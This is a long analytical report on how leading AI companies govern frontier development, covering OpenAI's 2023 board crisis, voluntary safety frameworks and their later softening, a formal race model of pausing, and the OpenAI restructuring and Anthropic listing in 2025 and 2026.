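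Another complaint was that Microsoft had reportedly tested a version of GPT-4 in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI-Microsoft body that reviewed models before release. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists that deployment among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal.

The most specific allegation is about GPT-4 Turbo, a faster version of GPT-4. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered no. Sutskever's memo appears to describe the same incident. But when OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, he did not know. He also no longer claimed to know whether Altman had opposed the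 review.

If Murati is right, Altman misled the executive in charge of safety about a safety procedure, which is serious even if the model was harmless. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that no board could accept such conduct. Musk's side paid for his opinion, and he gave it assuming that their version of the facts was correct.

The law firm WilmerHale examined the dismissal for the new board, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings. WilmerHale concluded that the decision arose from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It found that the old board's statement had accurately described the board's reasons and that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's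 conduct "did not mandate removal".

These findings are useful but hard to check, because OpenAI did not publish the full report (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024). The firm reported to a committee of Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board under the settlement that brought Altman back. Sutskever had no reason to doubt their independence, but he said he was too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

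WilmerHale's conclusion about safety also doesn't rule out concern about future products. A director can believe that every current product is safe and still decide to dismiss the chief executive, because the board must be able to trust him to say when a future product isn't. McCauley described roughly this worry when she testified that the stakes were "going to get a lot higher". The evidence shows that directors distrusted what Altman told them, and it includes sworn testimony that he made at least one false statement about a safety review. It does not show that they dismissed him to stop a particular model, or that any OpenAI release had come close to causing a disaster.

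### The new board and the safety departures

On 8 March 2024 the board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman and gave Altman back his seat. It added three directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. It also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and created an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The new directors knew far more about running large organizations than the old ones did, but Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that they lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

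Sutskever left in May. He and Jan Leike had led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike resigned the same week as Sutskever and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike clearly left in protest over safety, but Sutskever's departure should not be counted as a protest, since he testified that he had a "big new vision" that suited a new company better.

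Later that month, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticizing the company or revealing that the agreements existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign, though he believed this meant giving up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested shares. He may not have read them closely, but he was still responsible for them. OpenAI dropped the provisions and released most former employees from the promise not to criticize it.

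The agreements matter here because the old directors had depended on insiders for nearly everything they knew. A whistleblower hotline to the board doesn't help much if the company can threaten the savings of people who speak publicly after they leave. Many technology companies restrict what former employees may say, but the threat to shares they had already earned was much less common. None of the documents shows that OpenAI wrote the clauses to hide a particular danger.

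On 28 May 2024 the board created a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI announced at the same time that it had begun training its next frontier model. The committee's members were Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman, so the chief executive sat on the body meant to check his decisions. He left the committee that September, and it later acquired its present powers to oversee him.

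### Whether the structure or the board failed

Many people concluded that a nonprofit can't control a company that depends on outside capital and on employees who are free to leave. The events partly support this. The directors kept all their legal powers throughout the week, but those powers did not give them staff or computers. Even if the directors had prepared better, Microsoft could still have hired everyone.

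But Murati had provided most of the evidence against Altman and had accepted his job. If she had publicly backed the directors and explained why, employees might have split instead of signing almost unanimously. Toner later said that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind was blowing, without realizing that she was the wind. Murati says OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back.

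The other common conclusion is that this board simply acted badly, and the criticisms of its conduct are hard to dispute. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. WilmerHale found that the directors gave key stakeholders no notice, made no full inquiry and never let Altman answer their concerns. Murati, who shared many of those concerns, said the board's handling of the dismissal caused "complete and utter chaos", according to Financial Express' *My concern with Sam was…*.

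The secrecy is easier to defend. Directors who think a chief executive misleads people can't safely give him weeks of warning, and Altman's skill at organizing his return suggests that he would have used the time to fight his removal effectively. But the directors could have interviewed the witnesses named in the memo, secured Murati's public support and written a fuller explanation before they acted, and still have surprised him.

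An ordinary board would usually consult its largest investors before removing a chief executive, because those investors can vote the directors out. Microsoft could not vote out OpenAI's directors, so they may have forgotten how badly they needed its cooperation.

The directors' defeat is weaker evidence about whether they could have held back a model. Removing a chief executive whom most of the staff wanted to keep is about the hardest thing a board can attempt. Postponing one release for three months would probably have met much less resistance, because employees would have kept their jobs and most of the value of their shares, and Microsoft would still have had a working partner. The directors would still have needed someone inside the company to tell them that the model was a problem.

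## 2023 to early 2026: company promises to pause, and how they were kept

In September 2023, two months before OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, Anthropic published a policy under which a test result could stop a training run without anyone first having to persuade the chief executive. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own versions within eight months. These safety frameworks all work in roughly the same way. The company names an ability that its current precautions could not handle, such as helping someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. It then designs tests for that ability and lists the safeguards it would need. The company promises to stop if a model turns out to have the ability before those safeguards are ready. Such a promise is easiest to make before anyone knows which product it will delay or how much that product would earn.

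### How the first framework worked

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Version 1.0 of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* placed Claude 2, the company's best model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

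Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic would have to secure the weights well enough that criminals and terrorists would probably fail to steal them. Before anyone used the model's output, including Anthropic's own staff, world-class experts would have to try to get seriously dangerous help from it and fail.

Anthropic also had to notice the danger in time. It promised to test for the next level every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in method. It aimed to trigger a warning while the model still had about six times less effective compute than the dangerous level. Since four is less than six, no model could go from apparently harmless to dangerous between two tests. For example, if the danger began at 600 units, the warning would come at 100. A model tested at 99 units would not trigger it, but the next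 test, at 396 units, would do so before the model reached 600.

If a test triggered a warning and the required security was already in place, training could continue. Otherwise Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic could resume training after writing a better test and updating the policy. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the security was ready. If the model had already passed that level, staff would lock down the weights and executives would consider deleting them.

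Anthropic promised to manage its finances so it could afford all this. Existing customers would have kept the models they were using. At the British government's AI safety summit that November, Anthropic advised other developers to treat these safeguards as product requirements, so that missing a safety deadline would directly affect their ability to train and ship models.

Under the policy's one emergency exception, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially, after consulting governments, if a reckless actor such as a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe. But according to a footnote, a catastrophic risk from other companies' models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose one too.

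The sixfold margin proved hard to establish. In an October 2024 review of its first year, Anthropic acknowledged that in one area it had not designed its tests to show the margin, because its methods could not predict the margin with confidence. According to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company had also finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, but this was its own assessment. It then lengthened the testing interval from three months to six and replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. This was probably better science, but it left more to the judgement of the people who wrote the argument.

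### Who decides, who checks and who may make exceptions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models from low to critical on cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI scored each model with and without its safeguards. With safeguards in place, a model had to score "medium" or lower to be released, and "high" or lower to be developed further. In one worked example, OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach the critical level for cyberattacks within six months, and stops training it until safeguards bring the risk down. But OpenAI called a pause a last resort, and said that restricting a model to trusted users could count as a safeguard, so a model that scored "high" without safeguards might go to fewer users rather than be delayed.

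Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In it, the company described "critical capability levels" and said it would pause development or deployment, or take other protective steps, if a model approached one of these levels before the safeguards were ready. Google presented the framework as exploratory and aimed to have it working by early 2025.

The same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds above which they would consider risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This extended the promise to companies such as Meta, Amazon and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company), but no signatory faced a penalty for breaking it.

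| Promise | Who decides | Who checks | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | The board approves the policy and any change; a Responsible Scaling Officer carries it out | The officer reports each quarter to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | An extreme emergency, after consulting governments |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Outside auditors, as often as the company's own advisers, executives or board ask | None for rivals' behaviour |
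| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | No named person or body | Google would explore a role for outsiders | None listed, but Google expected to revise the whole framework |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Each company | Each company explains what part outsiders play, if any | None listed |

In every case, the company that would lose money from a delay also decides whether the condition for a delay has been met. OpenAI's promise of independent audits addressed this problem best in theory, but insiders decided when the audits would happen.

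### What happened when products were ready

The first big launch under OpenAI's framework came within five months. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the preparedness team's tests of GPT-4o into about a week before the launch on 13 May, and had invited staff to the launch party before the tests were finished. One person told the newspaper that OpenAI had basically failed at the process. The company said it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team said that the tests were completed, but that this was not the best way to do them.

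OpenAI's safety report, published after the launch in August, rated GPT-4o medium risk because of its persuasive text. The framework permitted release at that level, so the launch didn't break the rule. But tests that must finish by an announced launch date are unlikely to delay a release, because testers have no time to follow up a worrying result. The Safety and Security Committee could not have intervened, because the board created it two weeks after the launch.

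Several companies published their safety reports late in 2025, or not at all:

- Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March and published a short model card (a summary of a model's abilities and test results) about three weeks later. It called the early release experimental.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, on the ground that it was not a frontier model.
- xAI brought only a draft framework to the Paris deadline, then missed its own May deadline for a final one. It released Grok 4 in July and published both the framework and a model card in August.

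Google and OpenAI both said they had tested their models, and a missing report doesn't prove otherwise. But a report published weeks after a release comes too late to help anyone object to the release, and a company that can decide for itself which models count as "frontier" or "released" can avoid the obligation without openly breaking it.

OpenAI did delay one model that summer, its first large language model with open weights since GPT-2. Altman postponed it in June, saying that the researchers had done something unexpected and needed more time. On 11 July he postponed it again, this time for more safety tests, and pointed out that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released the models, called gpt-oss, on 5 August.

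Some evidence supports the stated reason. OpenAI had trained versions of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyberattacks, as a malicious user might, and reported that they still did not reach its "High" threshold. It also asked outside experts to review the method. However, the delay lasted less than three and a half weeks, and OpenAI meant to give the model away. OpenAI may also have wanted the time to improve the model, especially as Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, had just released a strong open one. OpenAI probably did want the tests, but it gave up little by delaying the release.

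Anthropic's framework had a clearer effect on Claude Opus 4, which the company released on 22 May 2025 under its level 3 safeguards. Anthropic had ruled out that its earlier models crossed the threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but it could not rule this out for Opus 4. It applied the stricter standard as a precaution, without having established that the model crossed the threshold. The safeguards took time to build, and Anthropic had already described them in October 2024, including filters that check users' requests and the model's answers as they are written. The framework therefore seems to have led Anthropic to prepare, which is arguably better than a pause because the safeguards were ready when the model was.

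Anthropic also changed the requirements shortly before it had to meet them. On 31 March it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it decided that level 3 security did not have to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that criminals were more likely to get around the filters than to steal the model, and that few employees were capable of theft. This may be right, but when a company relaxes a standard a week before it takes effect, outsiders can't tell whether it learned something new or was going to miss the deadline.

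### Independent scores

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded 16 companies on an earlier set of promises, made to the Biden administration from July 2023. They scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was about 50 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

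The method measures what companies disclose better than what they do. A company may have good reasons not to describe its security in public, so a zero for security could mean secrecy or neglect. The low scores do show how little the public can verify.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called in 2023 for a six-month pause, asked a panel of experts to grade seven companies on 33 indicators. In its July 2025 *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-minus. Meta and xAI got Ds, and the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek failed. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI as capable as people. The institute is a campaign group and the grades depend on judgement, but the American companies rank in roughly the order one would expect from their published frameworks.

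### Exceptions for rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its beta framework. It stopped tracking persuasion, the area in which GPT-4o had scored highest, and left that risk to its usage rules. It replaced the fixed limit of "medium" with a requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a highly capable model. It also added the clause that lets it lower its safeguards after a rival's dangerous release if the overall risk stays about the same, a judgment that nobody outside the company has to agree with.

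Anthropic had rejected this excuse in its 2023 footnote, but had since softened its own position too. In its October 2024 policy, it repeated its promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but said it might lower its requirements if a competitor went ahead without such safeguards. In that case it would acknowledge how much risk AI posed overall and press the US government to regulate.

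In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer promised to pause whenever its own safeguards fell short. The new version separated the safeguards Anthropic planned to put in place whatever others did from recommendations for the whole industry that it would not commit to following alone. The plans go into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are public but "not hard commitments". Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough, unless the case depends heavily on what rivals are doing.

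The two remaining promises to delay apply only to a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

1. Anthropic is in the lead. It has such a model or soon will, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It will then delay as needed until it can strongly argue that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
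2. Competitors are careful. Anthropic has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, "are able to make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained". It will then delay until it can "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors".

If a competitor adopts one better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it but will "not necessarily delay".

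These conditions don't cover the most likely case. If three companies are within a few months of each other, two of them careful and one careless, Anthropic has no clear lead and not all its competitors are safe, so neither promise applies. The evidence would also be hard to get, because companies keep their newest models secret. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and the same month it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. By July it had added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but outsiders can't hold it to a promise only to consider pausing.

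### The reasons and the replies

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, explained the change in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. Anthropic had hoped its unilateral commitments would lead to legislation or a treaty, but they had not. He also thought the company needed frontier models to study their dangers and to be heard on regulation. He doubted anyone would take its warnings about risk seriously if it stopped while others continued.

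Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave another reason for the change. He said the old policy pressured staff to understate a model's abilities in their risk assessments, because a high rating could lead to very expensive safeguards. GovAI described the same incentive to avoid declaring that a model had reached a threshold.

This is a real problem, and there were signs that it was becoming harder to manage. On 10 February, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was getting more difficult and was more subjective than it would like. But Karnofsky's argument supports more than one remedy. Anthropic could have kept the promise to pause and let outsiders decide whether a model had reached the threshold. Instead, it kept that decision for itself and removed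 most of the consequences of reaching the threshold. The new policy does require an outside review in some cases, but the reviewers can only publish their criticisms.

Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor, accepted that the argument made sense on its own terms, since Anthropic adds little danger by releasing something dangerous if OpenAI is willing to release the same thing. He objected to Anthropic's claim that it "cannot" commit to certain safeguards alone, and thought "will not" would be more accurate. He also thought the change showed that voluntary commitments don't work, because the company that seemed most committed to safety had given up the principle of not building what it could not confidently make safe.

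Anthropic's strongest claim was that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of AI development. The company conceded that this had not yet happened.

### Testing the argument with a race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. It has five variables:

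- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, its skill at building AI.
- *s* is the safety level it chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).
- *μ* is the highest capability a team can have. If it is large, skill matters more to the result than cutting corners does.

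Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to everyone else, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and call the leader's advantage Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can either let it win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) on average, or cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ and overtake, which is worth about *s* − Δ. The two payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

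The model does not measure time in months, but its units can be converted. Suppose complete safety takes 12 months of work, company A is 3 months ahead of company B, and enmity is 0.5. A can then spend 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 months on safety, which gives a 50 percent chance of disaster. With enmity at 1, it could spend only 3 months, and the chance would be 75 percent. With a 6-month lead and enmity at 0.5, it could spend all 12 months on safety. So the size of a company's lead limits how long it can safely pause, and enmity shortens that time.

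The table shows what happens if A, with its 3-month lead and enmity at 0.5, commits to a longer pause and B responds in its own interest.

| A's safety work | Winner | Winner's safety work | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | A | 6 months | 50% |
| 7 months | B | just under 4 months | 67% |
| 9 months | B | just under 6 months | 50% |
| 12 months | B | just under 9 months | 25% |

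Anthropic's argument holds for the 7-month pause, in which A gives up the race and B wins with less care than A would have taken. But the 12-month pause makes the world safer, even though A loses, because B only needs to finish before A, and A is so slow that B has time for many precautions. If A withdrew completely, B would have no competitor and could take the full 12 months.

The result changes if a third company, C, is one month behind B. If A withdraws or takes 12 months, B is racing C, and its one-month lead lets it spend only 2 months on safety. The chance of disaster rises from 50 to 83 percent. With three or more companies, a leader's withdrawal raises the risk if the gap between the second and third companies is smaller than the gap between the first and second. If capabilities are random, as the paper assumes, either gap is equally likely to be the larger one, and the withdrawal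 makes no difference on average. The argument therefore depends on the remaining companies being close together. That was plausible in early 2026, but Anthropic would have to show it each time. A pause by a company that isn't leading has much less effect.

The risk also depends on what companies know about each other. With two teams, enmity at 0.5 and *μ* at 1, the formulas give no risk of disaster if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The risk is 56 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if every team knows both. Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information, though they note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Real companies publish their test scores and hide their unreleased models, so they are somewhere between the last two cases.

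These results depend on the assumptions that one winner takes everything and that only the winner's precautions matter. In reality, companies release a series of AI systems, rivals can copy the leader's safeguards, and a release by a company that is behind can also do harm. The model also assumes that every team would choose complete safety if nobody were chasing it. Anthropic believes that some of its competitors would not, which would make its withdrawal more dangerous than it is in the model.

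The model also treats enmity as fixed, which is probably its most important assumption. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through shared technology, joint projects or agreements to stop racing. OpenAI once made a similar promise in its Charter, to help a careful rival. A well-timed pause might make an agreement to stop racing more likely by embarrassing competitors or alarming governments. Kaplan expected instead that a company that paused would lose its influence over both.

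## 2024 to 2026: how the leading AI companies are owned and controlled

OpenAI and Anthropic could soften their promises because their own boards and executives had the right to. Between 2024 and 2026, both companies changed who chooses those boards. OpenAI wanted to offer investors ordinary shares instead of capped returns, and Anthropic wanted to sell shares to the public.

### OpenAI becomes a public benefit corporation

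In 2024, OpenAI planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, began a review that October. Under Delaware law, she represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. She and Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California, pressed the company to change the plan, and in 2025 it agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists her conditions for allowing the deal to proceed on 28 October 2025. The California Attorney General (2025) set out similar conditions in a memorandum that OpenAI signed.

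Microsoft received 27 percent of the new company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took about 26 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation controls the company through its Class N shares, since a 26 percent stake would not normally be enough. These shares give it the sole power to appoint directors, however small its financial stake becomes. The Foundation can also remove directors, but neither attorney general's document describes this power as "sole", so someone else may be able to remove them too. Only the Foundation could appoint a replacement.

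The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell itself or, with an exception for acquisitions, to issue new shares that vote on directors. The Foundation's board could still give up the Class N shares, but it must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to losing its right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the proposal, but the memorandum gives him no veto, so he would probably have to go to court to stop it.

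### The rule on safety and profit

The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation balance profit against the public interest. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

Suppose testers think a model could help attackers, and a three-month delay to fix it would cost $2 billion. Anthropic's directors are allowed to weigh that loss against the danger, while OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider it. OpenAI therefore has the stricter rule on this point, contrary to what the two companies' reputations would suggest.

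A board could get around the rule by treating a launch date as a commercial matter, because the memorandum does not define "safety issue". A director could also sincerely argue that an early release serves the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, or that revenue does, because revenue pays for safety research.

### The Safety and Security Committee

A contract with the company gives the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The committee can demand safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model is below the risk thresholds in OpenAI's own framework. The nonprofit's board had already given the committee this power in a September 2024 resolution, before the restructuring. The attorneys general now require the Foundation to notify California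 before it makes any material change to the committee's authority.

The documents from the two attorneys general mention only the committee's power to halt a release. Its approval right is probably broad enough to also let it stop a training run or keep a model away from OpenAI's own staff.

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He sits on the Foundation's board and is not allowed to sit on the company's, but he can attend all the company board's meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The committee's other members are allowed to be directors of the company they oversee.

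In October 2025 the Foundation and the company had the same directors, except that Kolter sat only on the Foundation's board. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, argued in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* that this badly weakened the Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors, because its own directors would have had to dismiss themselves. Both attorneys general required a second Foundation director to be off the company's board within a year. The others may keep both seats, but those who do must take annual training on their separate duties, which the company's chief compliance officer helps to provide.

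Hedley had helped to organize Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring. The campaign's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), published afterwards, counts 20 concessions and calls the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a "substantial improvement" on the original proposal. Both judgements seem fair. The original proposal would have ended the nonprofit's control, while the final plan formally kept that control but left it mostly to people who also run the business.

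The attorneys general had the most leverage before they agreed, much as DeepMind's founders did before they sold. Since agreeing, the attorneys general have had rights to information. Senior OpenAI staff must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and a San Francisco court can hear disputes under the memorandum. The memorandum ends only if both sides consent in writing.

### Musk v. OpenAI

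Elon Musk tried to undo the restructuring in court. He claimed that OpenAI's leaders had accepted his donations for a charity and then turned it into a business for private gain. Marc Toberoff, his lead lawyer, said the day after the deal closed that the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct". The jury rejected the suit in May 2026, which left the new structure in place.

Musk owns a competing AI company, which gave him an interest in the outcome, but he was also one of very few private people who could plausibly sue over OpenAI's charitable purpose. His defeat leaves the two attorneys general as the main outsiders who can enforce the Foundation's duties, and both have said they do not object to the structure.

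### Anthropic's Trust and its founders

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one Class T share, which elects four of the company's seven directors but carries no right to profits and no vote on most other matters, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic intends the Trust to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Trustees have included Neil Buddy Shah, a global health executive, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice.

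The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive or halt a model themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They can replace directors, and the new directors could do either. This would work for a lasting disagreement about how to run the company, but it would be a slow way to stop a release planned for the following week.

Before the stock market listing, Anthropic added a second special share, a single Class F share held by a company called Founder LLC. It carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. Each of the seven co-founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four can decide how to vote the share. The founders also own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, including some options, which is roughly an eighth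 of the shares outstanding. That stake alone would have given them only limited influence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

The public bought Class A shares, which have one vote each. Amazon and Google mainly hold Class N shares, which have no votes. At OpenAI, by contrast, Class N shares control the company. Employees can also receive Class E shares, which have votes on a few special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the stock the employees have pledged to charity. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also compares the design with that of the New York Times, where a family trust elects most of the directors.

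Public investors therefore cannot elect any director at Anthropic without the founders' support, and they cannot change the Trust by themselves. In 2023 Anthropic disclosed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could alter the Trust without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concluded from the listing documents that the founders and employees together can now overrule the Trust.

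This matters most if the trustees and the founders fall out. Suppose the Trust's four directors voted to dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, over an unsafe release. At OpenAI in 2023, staff had to threaten to resign to reverse the dismissal of their chief executive. Anthropic's founders could instead ask employees to vote against the Trust. The trustees would know beforehand that they needed substantial support inside the company to win.

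The founders' special share eventually expires, and thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. He thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The directors it has chosen so far fit that description, including Jay Kreps, who ran a software company, and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Press figures for the size of the sale vary, mostly because they count different things. The company priced 980 million shares at $83 each, or $81.3 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). Existing holders sold 23.6 million of those shares and kept the proceeds. The banks then bought another 147 million shares from the company, which brought the total to 1.127 billion shares, worth $93.5 billion at the offer price (Anthropic, 2026). About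 $91.6 billion of that went to Anthropic before fees. Anthropic also sold shares privately to a group that included Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, for $26 billion according to The Tech Portal.

At the offer price, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion. ABC15's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) uses a figure of $1.5 trillion, which also counts shares that employees and others have a right to receive. At the first trade's price of $111.50, that larger figure rose to about $2 trillion.

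On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company must publish before a listing. It warned there that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at a near-term cost to shareholders. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Straits Times article relaying Reuters, had quoted a stronger warning from an earlier draft, that decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests".

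But thezvi thought Anthropic had played down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. By his reading, it told investors that it would slow AI development only if the whole industry did, and that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to build better AI. Amodei sounded more resolute on the day of the listing, when he said that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident in its systems and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The statements are compatible if he meant that Anthropic would hold back a particular model but not fall behind the industry for long. The company announced a delay eleven days after the listing.

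Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the public benefit duty. Any such discount was hard to see, since Anthropic priced the shares above its planned range of $70 to $78 and the price then rose by a third. Investors may have accepted the risk of costly safety decisions, or they may not have expected Anthropic to make many.

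Anthropic's contracts may restrict it more than its shareholders do. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. It must pay for much of this even if it doesn't use the computers, including $111 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon. A long pause would therefore leave it paying for idle computers. Google and Amazon, which are investors without a vote, will collect large sums from Anthropic over the coming decade.

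Anthropic can afford a short delay. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to cover nearly two years of payments at the first year's rate without any revenue, and the listing added more. The founders also have less reason than most to care about next quarter's share price, because they have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity. But they still have reasons to want the shares to rise, since each would keep about $4 billion at the offer price and a higher price would also give them more money for good causes.

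OpenAI had also planned to go public in 2026. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Altman said the company had postponed the listing to address safety concerns. His statement is weak evidence of the motive, because a company dealing with a series of security incidents would have had trouble selling shares anyway.

### What shareholders can sue over

The listing made it much easier for shareholders to sue Anthropic's directors for failing to balance profit and public benefit. Before the listing, shareholders needed a 2 percent stake to sue, which would have been worth more than $20 billion at the offer price. The threshold for listed companies is $2 million in shares, or about 24,100 shares at that price.

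Investors could use this right to claim that a delay ignored shareholders or that a release ignored the public. Either claim would probably fail, because Delaware law gives strong protection to an informed and disinterested board. More people can now bring an oversight claim too, but the listing did not make such claims easier to win.

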